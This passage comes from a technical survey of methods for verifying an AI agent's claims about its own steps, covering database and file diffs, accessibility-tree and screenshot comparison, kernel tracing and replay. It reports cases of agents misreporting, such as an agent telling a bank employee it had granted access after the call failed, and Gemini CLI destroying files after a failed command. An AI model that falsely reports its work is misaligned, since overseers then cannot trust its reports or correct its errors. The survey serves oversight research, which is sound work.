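Some Thinkingbox failures correspond to a false statement about one step. In one attempt, a bank employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for permission to make changes. The agent's call to grant it returned an error because the employee already had some access, but the agent still told the employee that it had updated the access. The comparison found 12 access records instead of the 13 in the reference state, and the missing record was the permission the agent claimed to have granted.

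Other failures involve true statements. An insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210, and the agent granted an extension until 15 October 2025, which the database recorded. The attempt failed because the customer had already used the two payment arrangements that the company's rules allowed in 12 months. "Granted a payment extension" would still be an accurate label for that step.

For the 477 workflows where the final message isn't judged, an attempt passes whenever the database is right, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might still describe its work wrongly. To judge a label, a checker needs the list of changed fields behind the pass or fail verdict, so it can match each claimed effect to its field.

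A required end state is also hard to obtain outside a test. Reviewers inspected every Thinkingbox workflow by hand and kept only those with a single correct outcome. The databases have only 72 to 231 rows and the time is fixed, so a reference state can even specify when a support ticket was last updated. Nobody prepares such a reference for the owner's September paperwork. In a live customer database, colleagues may edit other records between the two snapshots, and a diff alone doesn't show which process made a change.

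Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSkiller*, compare changes instead of end states. Their system generates practice tasks for training agents, each with a reference sequence of tool calls. Running that sequence from the initial database produces a set of changes, Δ_gold, and the agent's attempt produces another, Δ_agent. The attempt passes this check if

Δ_gold ⊆ Δ_agent

or in words, if the agent made every change that the reference sequence made. The program matches records by their contents and ignores their identifiers, because a new record often receives a random identifier that no reference could predict.

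The inclusion test allows extra changes because Sun and colleagues want to permit harmless additional operations. They check the agent's calls and messages separately. Used alone, the test would also pass an agent that had damaged an unrelated record. The table applies both kinds of comparison to the address update and gives the verdict on the label.

| What the agent changed | Matches the required end state | Includes the required changes | "Updated the client's address" |
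|---|---|---|---|
| The right client's address | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| The right address, plus a new duplicate of another client's record | No | Yes | Supported, with an extra change to list |
| The right address, plus another client's phone number | No | Yes | Supported, with an extra change to list |
| The wrong client's address | No | No | Contradicted |

For a label that describes one change, it is better to check only that the recorded changes include it, because the label doesn't rule out others. A label such as "Changed only the client's address" needs a stricter comparison, which also checks that any other changes are on a list of permitted ones.

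### Effects that leave no difference

An edit that exists only in a program's memory doesn't appear in a file diff. If the agent corrects a figure in an open spreadsheet, the label "Corrected the total" can be true even though no file on the disk has changed, so an empty diff neither confirms nor refutes it. An empty diff would contradict "Saved the corrected report", unless an automatic save had already written the correction before the first snapshot.

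The harness that Yu and colleagues built tries to track unsaved work by counting clicks, typing, key presses and drags in each window since the last save shortcut. After six of these actions, it reminds the agent to save. It doesn't recognise saves made through a menu, so it can issue a reminder about a document that is already saved. It also counts clicks that change nothing. The count is a useful prompt to check the file, but it isn't evidence of what the file contains.

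A report of an empty diff should always include the scope, as in "no new PDF in Documents, Downloads or Desktop", because the agent may have saved its only copy of the output outside that scope, such as on a network drive, on a USB stick or in a second user's folder.

Reading is harder to detect because it normally doesn't change a file's contents. File systems can record when a program last opened a file, but many update that time only occasionally to save work. Copying data to another computer usually leaves the original file unchanged too. If an agent opens the client list and pastes it into a web form, the list has the same hash afterwards. The labels "Checked the client list" and "Sent the client list to a supplier" can both correspond to an empty diff, so comparing files can't show which is correct.

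### Changes made and reversed between snapshots

One label often covers several actions. Comparing one snapshot from before the group (s₀) with one from after it (sₙ) gives only the net diff. This diff omits every item x for which x(s₀) = x(sₙ), even if the agent changed x and then changed it back.

Suppose an agent does three things under the label "Saved the September report as PDF":

| Action | Diff for that action alone |
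|---|---|
| Copies the client list to a shared folder | `+ Shared/clients.csv` |
| Exports the report | `+ Documents/September report.pdf` |
| Deletes the copy of the client list | `− Shared/clients.csv` |

The net diff contains only the PDF and supports the label. The diffs for each action also support it, but they show that the client list was in a shared folder for a while, where another person could have opened it or a synchronisation program could have uploaded it. A net diff also omits temporary changes to permissions and security settings.

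A net diff can also make a true label look false. If a label says "Backed up the settings, changed the language and removed the backup", the backup file is in neither snapshot, so a checker that looked for it in the net diff would not find it and might wrongly mark the label as contradicted.

Checking n actions separately takes n + 1 snapshots instead of two. This requires a lot of computation if each snapshot hashes every file in full, but fairly little if it lists only file sizes and modification times or uses copy-on-write layers. Snapshots still miss a file that a single command creates, uses and deletes before the next snapshot. Change notifications can record some of these short-lived changes.

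Separate checks can also stop a mistake before the next action makes it worse. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, described losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Gupta had asked it to move the contents of a project folder into a new folder. By Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name. Each later move then gave another file that same name and overwrote the previous one.

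Listing the parent folder right after the creation command would have shown that "Created the new folder" was false while every file was still intact. A check after the first move would also have caught the problem, because the destination was a file, not a folder. For "Moved the files", the right postcondition is that every hash from the old folder now appears in the new one. Testing this only at the end would have revealed the loss, but restoring the files would have required a first snapshot that kept their contents as well as their hashes.

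## Comparing the interface before and after a step

Many programs keep their data where a checker can't take a snapshot of it. For the customer database, the owner's machine may have only the page a browser draws from the server's replies. The checker can then compare the interface before and after the step, either as structure (the elements on a page and their values) or as a screenshot.

### Diffs of page structure

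A browser draws a web page from a tree of elements called the document object model, or DOM. From the DOM it derives an accessibility tree, a structured list of controls with their names and values, which screen readers and other assistive software use. Many desktop programs provide one too. The accessibility tree is usually more convenient than the DOM for checking labels because it omits most elements that affect only the layout.

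In the September log, the agent updated the client's address with a tool call. Suppose that it had instead opened the client's page in a browser, edited the address and clicked "Save". The diff of the accessibility tree might be:

```
- text "Address: 9 Station Road"
+ text "Address: 14 Mill Lane"
+ status "Client updated"
- text "Last edited 12 Sep 09:14"
+ text "Last edited 30 Sep 16:44"
- text "3 colleagues online"
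+ text "4 colleagues online"
```

The simplest way to compute such a diff is to write each tree out as text and compare the two texts line by line. agent-browser, a command-line tool for browser agents, does this, and its *Diffing* documentation lists options for restricting the comparison to one part of the page or to interactive elements. The second option would be a poor choice here because it would probably drop every line above, since none of them is a control.

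When a list of clients changes its sort order, a line-by-line diff can show unchanged entries as removals and additions. Matching elements by role and name, or by an identifier, avoids this. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes a web agent that compares the controls in each section of a page and sorts them into added, removed and modified. For long lists, however, the agent writes a new summary from a screenshot and returns an empty diff. A label checker using this method would have to treat those lists as unexamined rather than unchanged, or it would wrongly reject a label such as "Deleted the duplicate client".

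Exact matching of whole trees is too strict for most live pages. *WebOperator* (2025) uses a looser check when its agent returns to an earlier page to try another route. It looks for the element the agent used there and checks that the surroundings are much the same. A label checker can similarly find an element, such as an address field, in both snapshots and compare its values.

Once the checker has located the right elements, it can test a postcondition on them directly. One test in *RecreationWorld* confirms that the panel for a web page tab is hidden, then clicks the tab. It then confirms that the panel is no longer hidden and contains the expected text, and that a neighbouring tab is not selected.

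Most diffs are small. *Region4Web* (2026) found that 52.9% of agents' steps within a page added or removed no DOM elements, and that 74.4% changed fewer than 5% of them. This makes diffs easy to inspect, but also means that an unchanged set of elements is weak evidence that a step failed. Typing in a box or ticking an option changes a value but may not add or remove any elements.

### Changes reported by the browser

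Snapshots taken before and after a step miss a message that appears and disappears between them. A script in the page can catch it with a MutationObserver, a browser feature that reports changes to the DOM. MDN, a reference site for web developers, lists the kinds of change a script can request: elements added or removed (`childList`), changed attributes, and changed text (`characterData`). The browser queues a record of each change and delivers the records to the script shortly afterwards. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies pages that change between an agent's observation and its click, the overhead of this monitoring depends on the number of relevant changes, not on the size of the page.

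These records have gaps. The current contents of a text box are not part of the DOM's attributes or text, so typing a new address may produce no record, and the checker has to read the box directly. An element can also move or change size because the layout changes elsewhere. *Atomicity for Agents* uses a second browser feature, ResizeObserver, to detect size changes.

A message recorded after a step may have been hidden from the user, or may have later stopped being true. *WebRISE* (2026), a method for testing web pages written by language models, separates conditions that held at some point from conditions that must hold in the final stable state. It also accepts hidden text as evidence about the DOM, but not as proof that the text is visible. For example, some pages contain "Client updated" from the start and reveal it only after a successful save. A checker that only searched the DOM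 for those words would find them before the agent acted.

### Filtering out unrelated changes

Some parts of an interface, such as clocks, adverts, news feeds and the number of colleagues online, change by themselves. One way to find them is to take two snapshots a few seconds apart before the agent acts. Anything that differs between the two changed without the agent, so the checker can give it less weight when comparing the interface before and after the step. The checker can also replace times with a placeholder and skip frames that load adverts.

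*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a coarser approach, used for an agent that came second in a competition on live websites. The harness compares fingerprints of the page taken before and after each action. Each fingerprint consists of the page's URL, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position and keyboard focus. It usually stays the same when a clock on the page ticks, but also when "12 Mill Lane" is corrected to "14 Mill Lane", because the text length doesn't change. Han ran into this problem with pop-up descriptions on charts and added a hash of the page text for those cases.

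The first version of the fingerprint also ignored frames, which are separate pages embedded in the main one. After a successful click inside a frame, the harness reported "no detectable change" and the agent abandoned the action. The fingerprint can still miss changes to images and to canvases, which are areas where a page draws its own graphics.

Timing can also help separate changes caused by a step from changes the page made itself. *Coral* (2026), a tool that describes changing pages to blind and low-vision people, records recent clicks and key presses alongside DOM changes. If there was no recent input, it treats a change as one the page may have made itself. Recent input is weaker evidence that the user caused a change, since an advert can load just after a click.

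Filters can remove the evidence needed to verify a label. Ignoring times would discard "Last edited 30 Sep 16:44", one of the more useful lines in the diff above, and ignoring order would discard the only visible effect of "Sorted the clients by name". It is safer to test the postcondition on the unfiltered snapshots and use filters only to shorten the list of other changes.

### A new address that the server hasn't stored

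Even a perfect diff of the client's page may not show whether the server accepted a change. To feel faster, many web applications use optimistic updates, displaying a change immediately and sending it to the server in the background. If the server rejects the change, the page should restore the old value.

| Moment | Address on the page | Address on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 9 Station Road | 9 Station Road |
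| Just after the click on "Save" | 14 Mill Lane | 9 Station Road |
| Later, if the server accepts | 14 Mill Lane | 14 Mill Lane |
| Later, if the server refuses | 9 Station Road, with an error | 9 Station Road |

The page can be identical in the second and third rows. A snapshot from either moment supports the label "Entered the new address" but doesn't show whether "Updated the client's address in the customer database" is true. If the connection fails, a badly written page may keep showing the new address indefinitely. A message such as "Client updated" helps only if the page waits for the server's reply before showing it, and the DOM doesn't show whether the page waited.

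*Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) describes a harness with three checks of increasing strength, all made through the interface. The weakest uses the same screen after the save and tests whether the form has closed without an error and the new value or a confirmation number is visible. A stronger check opens the record again. The strongest reads the record in a separate, read-only browser session, which has none of the first session's temporary data. The same-screen check is the default because reloading some pages would resubmit the form. None of the three detects a write that reaches the server after the check.

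Reopening a record can introduce errors. The checker could open the wrong client's record unless it searches by a unique identifier, and a careless text search could find $500 inside $5,000. Abrich's harness guards against both errors and ignores hidden fields.

The text of a page can be informative. In one of Abrich's experiments, a crash wiped an agent's memory after it had saved the first item in a batch. Agents that could see only form controls and links created duplicate records in 21 of 32 runs. Agents that could also read the page's text created none in a new set of 32 runs. The saved record was always in the text before the agent's next save, although in 12 runs the agent first had to open a list or search page. Several other conditions also changed, including the agents' ability to keep notes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

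### Comparing screenshots pixel by pixel

Some programs have no usable accessibility tree, and a remote desktop sends only a picture. The checker then has to compare screenshots, which should cover the same window at the same size. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* brings the target window to the front and captures it again a short time after each input action. It marks the action with a tick, but the tick means only that it delivered the click or keystrokes as requested. (How long to wait before the second capture depends on the effect, a problem for later.)

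A basic comparison converts both pictures to grey and marks each pixel whose brightness changed by more than a threshold τ. With G and G′ for the grey levels before and after,

M(x, y) = 1 if |G′(x, y) − G(x, y)| > τ, and 0 otherwise

The total number of marked pixels is rarely useful, because an animated advert can change far more of them than a successful save. Their location is more informative. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, turn the marked pixels into a short list of regions as follows:

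1. Draw a box around each connected group of changed pixels.
2. Remove boxes of two pixels or less, and boxes that lie entirely in the status bar at the top of the screen.
3. Enlarge each remaining box by five pixels on every side.
4. Merge two boxes if they are very close together and changed pixels fill enough of the combined area. Repeat until no pair qualifies.
5. Number the boxes from top to bottom and left to right, and draw them on both screenshots.

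The second step removes most clock updates, but it would also remove the evidence for "Muted the sound" on a desktop that shows the volume icon in that bar. Converting to grey can hide a change between two colours of similar brightness.

Small visual changes cause false alarms. Abrich tested pixel-based guards in 105 runs over a Windows remote desktop, which compresses the picture as video. The guards allowed no writes to the wrong record, but they stopped 40 runs unnecessarily. Ten of those stops came from shifts of one or two pixels, and another 13 came from blinking text cursors or a picture that was still sharpening.

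### Evidence-First Reflection

Pixel comparison finds where the screen changed but not what the change means, so many agents use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to interpret it. In the design that Ma and colleagues studied, a planner chooses the next goal, an operator carries out an action, and a "reflector" uses the screenshots from before and after to judge whether the action worked.

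The analysis covered 223 failed runs on OSWorld-Verified, a set of Linux desktop tasks, by an agent that used the model GUI-Owl-32B. Wrong judgements by the reflector caused 61 of the failures. The reflector misread the difference between the screenshots in 43 of these, and read it correctly but drew the wrong conclusion in the other 18.

Their alternative, Evidence-First Reflection, separates the two tasks:

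1. A program marks the changed regions with the procedure above and circles the place where the agent clicked.
2. A model receives both marked screenshots and a bare description of the action, such as "Click at coordinate (519,232)". It describes what changed in each region and labels the region as relevant or as noise.
3. The program removes the noise regions from the description and redraws the screenshots without their boxes.
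4. The model, in a second call, receives the cleaned screenshots, the description and the intended action. It then judges whether the action succeeded.

In one example, the agent intended to click "By date" in a browser's history to sort the entries. The first call described five changed regions: the mouse pointer had moved, the page address had changed, the selected mode had switched from "By group" to "By date", the message in the middle had changed, and the taskbar clock had advanced. It marked the clock as noise. Only the second call received the agent's goal of sorting by date.

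Ma and colleagues withhold the intention from the first call because a model told which result to expect may report that result, or look only where it should appear. In another of their examples, an agent typed a course into the Wednesday 12:00 cell of a timetable and accidentally deleted the contents of other cells. The ordinary reflector found the course in the right cell and accepted the step. The two-stage version detected the missing text elsewhere and rejected the step. The agent then undid the edit and tried again.

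Researchers checked the reflector's judgements by hand, in one of the few direct measurements of verdicts on single steps. Accuracy rose from 80.39% to 87.50%. Failures caused by misreading the difference fell from 43 to 14, while those caused by a wrong conclusion fell only from 18 to 13.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured the share of whole tasks that the agent completed:

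| Version | Tasks completed | Change from full method (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.83% | |
| First call also receives the intention | 43.45% | −1.38 |
| No marked regions | 42.11% | −2.72 |
| Marked regions, but a single call | 38.13% | −6.70 |
| Ordinary reflector | 37.86% | −6.97 |
| Second call receives no screenshots | 34.25% | −10.58 |

Revealing the intention lowers the score by 1.38 points, or about five of the 361 tasks, so the evidence for hiding it is modest. Separating description from judgement matters much more, and marking the regions without separating the calls gives almost no improvement. In the last row, judging from text alone did worse than the ordinary reflector, which is a reason not to save storage by keeping only a written description of each change.

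To check a label with this method, one would give the second call the claimed effect instead of the intended action, and not show the label to the first call. The 87.50% might not carry over, because the reflector's instructions are more lenient than a label check. They count partial progress as success and allow it to assume that some clicks worked even though nothing visible changed. For example, opening the export dialog is progress towards a PDF, but the label "Saved the September report as PDF" would still be false.

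Other verifiers have more than two possible answers. The one in *EchoPath* (2026) separates "succeeded" from "progressed", "pending" and "blocked", and counts an opened save dialog only as progress. However, it treats an unchanged screen as blocked, so it would wrongly reject a save that changes nothing on screen. *OS-Themis* (2026) is closer to what a label check needs, because its verifier is instructed to answer "uncertain" when proof is missing and not to accept the agent's own account as proof.

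A correct description can still lead to a wrong verdict. In one failed run, an agent had to name an image `export.jpg` but named it `export.jpg.jpg`. The first call's description included the doubled extension, but the second call classified it as harmless. A string comparison of the two names would have caught the error.

### How well models see what changed

Marking the regions helps because models often overlook small differences. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) altered one visual property of one element on a web page, such as its colour, spacing or wording, and asked 13 models to list the differences between the two screenshots. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 40.7% of 3,900 changes. Larger changes in pixels were not reliably easier to find, but results varied greatly with the kind of change. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of altered texts, while no model found more than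 26.7% of altered colour gradients. Step labels usually concern text and controls, so the overall figure probably understates how many of the relevant changes models would find.

Zhang and colleagues also included 500 pairs of identical screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 reported a difference in 0.4% of these, compared with 24.2% for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Multiple-choice questions give higher scores. In *VDiff-Bench* (2026), 11 models identified the correct difference 35.8% to 89.6% of the time. Several of the weaker models often answered that there was no difference, although every pair had one.

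Desktop-Delta Bench, the source of the recorded mouse and keyboard entries in the September log, tests how well models understand ordinary desktop steps. Pillai and colleagues took 1,550 pairs of screenshots from recordings of office work. Each pair shows the screen just before and just after the action's one-second window. Without seeing the task, a model has to identify the type of action and give its details, such as the text entered. The table shows the best F1 score among eight models for each type. F1 combines the share of a model's answers of that type that were right with the share of real cases it found, and 1 is perfect.

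| Action | Best F1 | Best score for exact details |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.96 | Scored by distance |
| Text entry | 0.95 | 84.4% |
| Drag | 0.76 | Scored by distance |
| Scroll | 0.70 | 90.9% |
| Key command | 0.66 | 46.4% |

Clicks make up 70.8% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "click" would have an F1 of 0.83 for clicks. Key commands are the hardest to identify, and they include Ctrl+S, which may have no visible effect.

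In a second test, models had to put three shuffled screenshots in order. When all three came from the same recording, the best score was 65.1%. In 105 other cases, one screenshot came from a different recording. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the mismatched screenshot in up to 97.1% of these cases, but in its best setting for that task it ordered the remaining two correctly only about half the time. Although a log with reliable timestamps makes this ordering unnecessary, the scores suggest that models often misunderstand how one screen leads to the next.

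These tests measure how well a model infers an action from its effect. A label checker already has the action and has to check for its effect, so the scores don't directly measure accuracy on labels. Real logs are also messier than the test data, because reviewers removed pairs in which the second picture didn't clearly reflect the action or several actions could have produced the same change. This removed 43% of the candidate pairs, leaving 1,550 of 2,732. A label checker can't discard such steps and would have to leave many of them undecided.

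### Program state and pixels

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) argues for relying on program state (files, application data and the DOM) before pixels, because different states can produce the same screenshot. A spreadsheet cell can display 1,240 whether it contains a typed number or a formula, so a screenshot of the cell can't show whether the label "Replaced the total with a formula" is correct, however good the model's vision.

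StateAct's main agent works through code and calls on a second agent to use the screen when necessary. With Claude Opus 4.8, it fully completed 26.9% of 108 long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 20.6% for an agent that worked from screenshots. Its average partial score was 61.6%, compared with 54.8%, and it cost roughly a ninth as much per task. It used the screen in only 28 tasks. A version with only a command line had a partial score of 45.9%, lower than the screenshot agent's. That version also lacked StateAct's helper agents and final check, so the lack of screen access may explain only part of the drop.

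StateAct's advantage nearly disappeared on the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, where it completed 78.4% and the screenshot agent completed 77.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gap on longer tasks to small misreadings that accumulate over hundreds of steps. Misreadings don't accumulate when checking a single label, where the main difficulty is that some effects never appear on the screen.

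Abrich's results give a rough idea of how common those effects are. A small vision model compared the first and last screenshots of 160 desktop runs in four applications it had not been trained on. It caught 52.1% of the failed runs and wrongly rejected 6.9% of the successful ones. Abrich attributes about 45% of the silent failures to errors in files, mail folders or settings that could not be seen in the screenshots. Each run was a whole task, so the share could be quite different for single steps.

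However, access to program state does not guarantee a correct verdict. When StateAct's agent announces that it has finished, a separate model inspects the saved result without seeing the agent's account. In one task, this model found that a calendar contained only 8 of the 14 events in the downloaded file. But it also approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. StateAct reports that a structural check, such as one for a missing file or a wrong location, could have caught only 14 of these. Most of the others were wrong values or misread instructions. The checking model worked from the same sources as the agent and often interpreted them the same way.

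For some labels, a screenshot is better evidence than program state. Yang and colleagues accept that program state offers no advantage when the task concerns layout, image editing or the appearance of a chart. A presentation file records a table's position, but fonts and line breaks also affect whether the table covers the text below it. In such cases, *RecreationWorld* uses a vision-language model to answer questions like "Does the screen show a U-shaped parabola curve?" Many labels need both kinds of check. For "Added a chart of September sales", a screenshot can show whether the chart is readable, and the spreadsheet file can show whether its bars come from the September figures.

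## Deciding whether the step caused the change, and what replay can show

A diff of files, database rows or screens shows that something changed between two moments, but not what changed it. Suppose the owner exported the September report at the office that afternoon, and a sync program copies the Documents folder between the office computer and the agent's. At 16:42 the agent works through the export dialog, but a notification takes the keyboard focus and the export never starts. Twenty seconds later the sync program delivers the office copy. The new file has the right name, opens as a PDF and contains September's figures, so it satisfies the postcondition even though the label "Saved the September report as PDF" is false.

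The owner has a usable PDF and may not care where it came from, but will care in October if they leave the export to the agent and no office copy arrives. The opposite error can happen when a sync program removes a file just after the agent saves it, making a true label look false.

### Rival causes

Sync programs are only one of the rivals that a checker has to consider.

| Rival cause | How it can produce the claimed change |
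|---|---|
| Background sync | It delivers a file that another computer wrote |
| Autosave | The office program writes the document just before the agent's own "Save" fails |
| Another user | A colleague corrects the same client's address |
| Another agent | A second agent working for the owner creates the same reminder |
| An earlier step finishing late | A slow first export completes while the agent is trying again |

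In the last case, the agent produced the file, but with a different step. A verifier with a "pending" outcome, like EchoPath's, could have delayed its verdict on the first attempt.

"The step caused the change" can mean that the agent's actions wrote the file, or that there would have been no file without them. Usually both are true or both are false. But if the agent's export had worked and the office copy had arrived a minute later, the agent would have saved the PDF even though the owner would have had one anyway. "Saved" means only that the agent wrote the file, which can be tested by tracing the file write to the process that made it. Replay tests whether the file would have existed without the step.

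### Watching the computer while the agent does nothing

The easiest control is to take two snapshots with no action between them. This also identifies clocks and adverts on a web page. To judge whether a step caused a change, the checker should make the idle interval as long as the step and repeat it. If a change appears in none of *n* independent idle intervals, its true rate per interval could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is about 10% for 30 intervals.

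An idle interval just before the step also gives earlier actions time to finish, so that their effects fall into the "before" snapshot.

If a test uses measuring tools such as snapshots, its control must use them too. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets agents return to saved states, on tasks that included video games. Taking a snapshot can shift the timing of a game's frames, so the study included a version that took snapshots but never returned to one. This version scored higher than an agent without snapshots but lower than the full system. Without this control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from returning to saved states.

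Idle intervals work well for changes that recur, such as log entries and cache files, but they are nearly useless for one-time changes, such as the arrival of the office copy of the report. Thirty idle intervals that morning would have contained no new PDF, so the checker would have wrongly attributed the one that appeared at 16:42 to the agent.

### Tracing writes to a process

Programs normally access the disk through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder in the kernel can therefore log which process made each write. The recent tools for agents use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

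Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used eBPF to connect the replies of an agent's model with what the agent's processes then did. AgentSight captures the replies in decrypted form, records system calls, and links the two using three clues:

- **Descent:** the process that acted is the agent's own or one that it started, directly or indirectly.
- **Timing:** the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
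- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command from the reply also appears in the system call.

In one test, this reduced 521 events to 37. In the sync case, AgentSight would record no write to `September report.pdf`, because it keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants. If the export would have to come from one of those processes, the missing write contradicts the label.

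It is harder to tell whether a desktop agent's step caused a change. When an agent clicks "Export", the office program writes the file. If the owner opened that program before the agent started, the write comes from outside the agent's process tree even when the label is true. Published tests of these tracing tools mostly used coding agents and scripts, whose commands run as child processes, so the results may not apply to clicks. One remedy is to give the agent its own login session or virtual machine and attribute all writes by programs there to the agent. This still doesn't distinguish an autosave from the agent's save, since the same process may perform both.

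A provenance graph extends these links into chains. Its nodes are processes and files, and its edges are events such as reads and writes. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, put a mark on the agent's process and spread it by four rules:

1. A marked process passes the mark to any process it starts.
2. A marked process marks each ordinary file it writes.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
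4. A marked process marks its parent when it ends.

In their notation, τ is a row of ones and zeros showing which nodes have the mark, and *C* is a matrix containing the link that one event creates. Each event then updates the marks by

τ′ = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

where ⊗ follows the link and ∨ keeps every existing mark. In this model, marks spread but never disappear. Cui and colleagues ran a scripted chain of events 30 times with each of two storage methods on each of two computers, and the system rebuilt the expected graph in all 120 runs. This shows that the rules work as designed on one known chain, but not how often they assign ordinary changes to the right cause.

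The sync case shows that the rules can link a file to the wrong process. If the agent had saved any other file in Documents that day, the sync program would have become marked when it read that file for uploading. It would then have marked the office copy of the report on delivery, so the graph would connect that PDF to an agent that had nothing to do with it. A checker should look at which process wrote the file as well as whether the file has a mark.

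Following files has an advantage when an effect comes late. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentLoupe* on a job that an agent scheduled and the system's scheduler ran an hour later. The scheduler doesn't descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window. AgentLoupe had attached a label to the files the agent wrote, and the label passed to the process that later opened and ran them. Each independent prompt starts a new label linked to the old one, which limits how far labels spread. Labels can still be too coarse for checking single steps. In this test, one label covered five exchanges with the model.

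| System | What connects a change to the agent | Slowdown in its own tests | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Process descent, timing, matching arguments | 0.4–4.9% | Programs outside the agent's process tree; long delays |
| Agent-Warden | Marks on processes and files | 0.2–3.5% | Network connections, pipes, memory-mapped writes; marks lost on restart |
| AgentLoupe | Labels on processes, files and network connections | 4.5–8.0% | Rates of false and missing links not measured |

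A missing write counts against a label only if the trace would have recorded the write had it happened. This is hard to establish even for older and broader tools. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) describes CamFlow, which records information flows across a whole Linux system, and acknowledges that CamFlow may miss some flows and that nobody had formally evaluated its completeness. Recorded links also need careful interpretation. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents its recorded links as structural relations, such as which call led to which tool, and does not claim that they establish what an action was for.

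### Running the step again, and leaving it out

To test whether a change depended on the step, a checker can restore the snapshot from before the step, perform the recorded actions and save the end state. It then restores the same snapshot, waits equally long without acting, and saves that end state too. If Δ₁ is the set of changes with the step and Δ₀ the set without it, the changes to attribute to the step are

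Δ₁ \ Δ₀

or in words, those that appear only when the step runs. Repeating both runs shows whether the result is stable.

Leaving a single click out of a replay can do damage. Without the click that opens the export dialog, for example, the keystrokes for "September report.pdf" would go into the spreadsheet. It is safer to leave out every action the label covers and compare the states before the next step begins.

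A replay has to restore memory as well as files, because unsaved edits, open dialogs and the keyboard focus exist only in memory. The clock and the random numbers also have to be the same in both runs. Otherwise, exported files can have different creation times and new records can have different identifiers, whether or not the step matters. Network replies vary too, so the replay has to take them from a recording.

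Classic record-and-replay tools solve much of this for single programs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool for Linux. It records everything unpredictable that crosses the boundary between a program and the kernel, mainly the results of system calls and the timing of interruptions. During replay, rr feeds these back at the same points, so the program repeats its original computation exactly. Recording and replay each take less than twice the normal time for programs that do little in parallel.

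During replay, rr gives the program the recorded results of its file operations instead of carrying them out again, so replaying an export creates no PDF. The recording is good evidence of the original run because it can show whether the office program made a system call to write the file and what the kernel returned. It can't show what would have happened without the click, because the program would then make different system calls, for which the recording has no results.

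Planarian restores a state from which the agent can act again. Each saved state, or statepoint, combines the memory of running processes, a snapshot of the file system and a position in the log of calls to remote services. To create one, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish, freezes the agent's sandbox (the isolated environment where its local tools run), saves all three parts and lets the sandbox continue. To return to a statepoint, it undoes later remote changes in reverse order, then restores the files and processes. On administration and database tasks, Planarian added 1% to 3% to the running time.

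Planarian can also fork a statepoint into two sandboxes, so the checker can compare what happens with and without the step. This works for local state, but a forked sandbox isn't allowed to use a remote service that can only undo changes, because the two branches would interfere with each other. For such a service, the checker would have to run one version, roll everything back and then run the other. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the agent's part of the remote service. In a shared customer database, a change by someone else is one of the rival causes the checker is trying to test, and this assumption rules it out in advance.

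### Finding the step behind a result

Several 2026 papers use replay to find the step that made an agent fail. They measure effects on whole tasks, so applying their results to step labels is an inference.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. For each of 62 failed runs, a second model chose one step and proposed a replacement action. A program rebuilt the state before that step by repeating every earlier action, continuing only if each reply matched the recording byte for byte. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from the original action. The score was the difference between the two success rates.

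Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, although none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The control runs, which continued from the agent's original action, were necessary. When a program picked a step at random and repeated the original action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without the control, an intervention that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

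The result can depend heavily on which step is changed. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about refunds. When a model rewrote the email, the agent usually succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five when it continued from the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund the agent had issued just before the email. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five when it repeated the original refund.

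In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures recur, using 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The same failure recurred 67.97% of the time in plain reruns, and 80.78% of the time when they replayed the recorded model and tool replies up to a chosen point and let the system continue from there. It recurred in all three attempts for 41.42% of cases with plain reruns and 52.43% with replay. A label checker removes one source of variation by repeating the recorded actions instead of asking the model to choose again. But a single replay is still weak evidence if other programs can affect the result.

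If a replay lets the model choose a step again, the model also chooses all the later steps again, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. To address this, Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome.

A change can also require more than one step. Exporting a PDF takes both opening the dialog and confirming the file name, so leaving out either step prevents the file from being created, and each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example where a failure required two mistakes, the mistakes received 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and an irrelevant third step received about zero. All the demonstrations used simulated tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects.

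Some reported "replays" don't execute anything. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaced single steps in failed runs and counted 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) as repaired. The system executed the changed version only for programming problems, which account for 201 of the repairs. A model predicted the outcome for the other 354, which were in arithmetic, web research and medical browsing. Such a prediction isn't evidence that a file or record changed.

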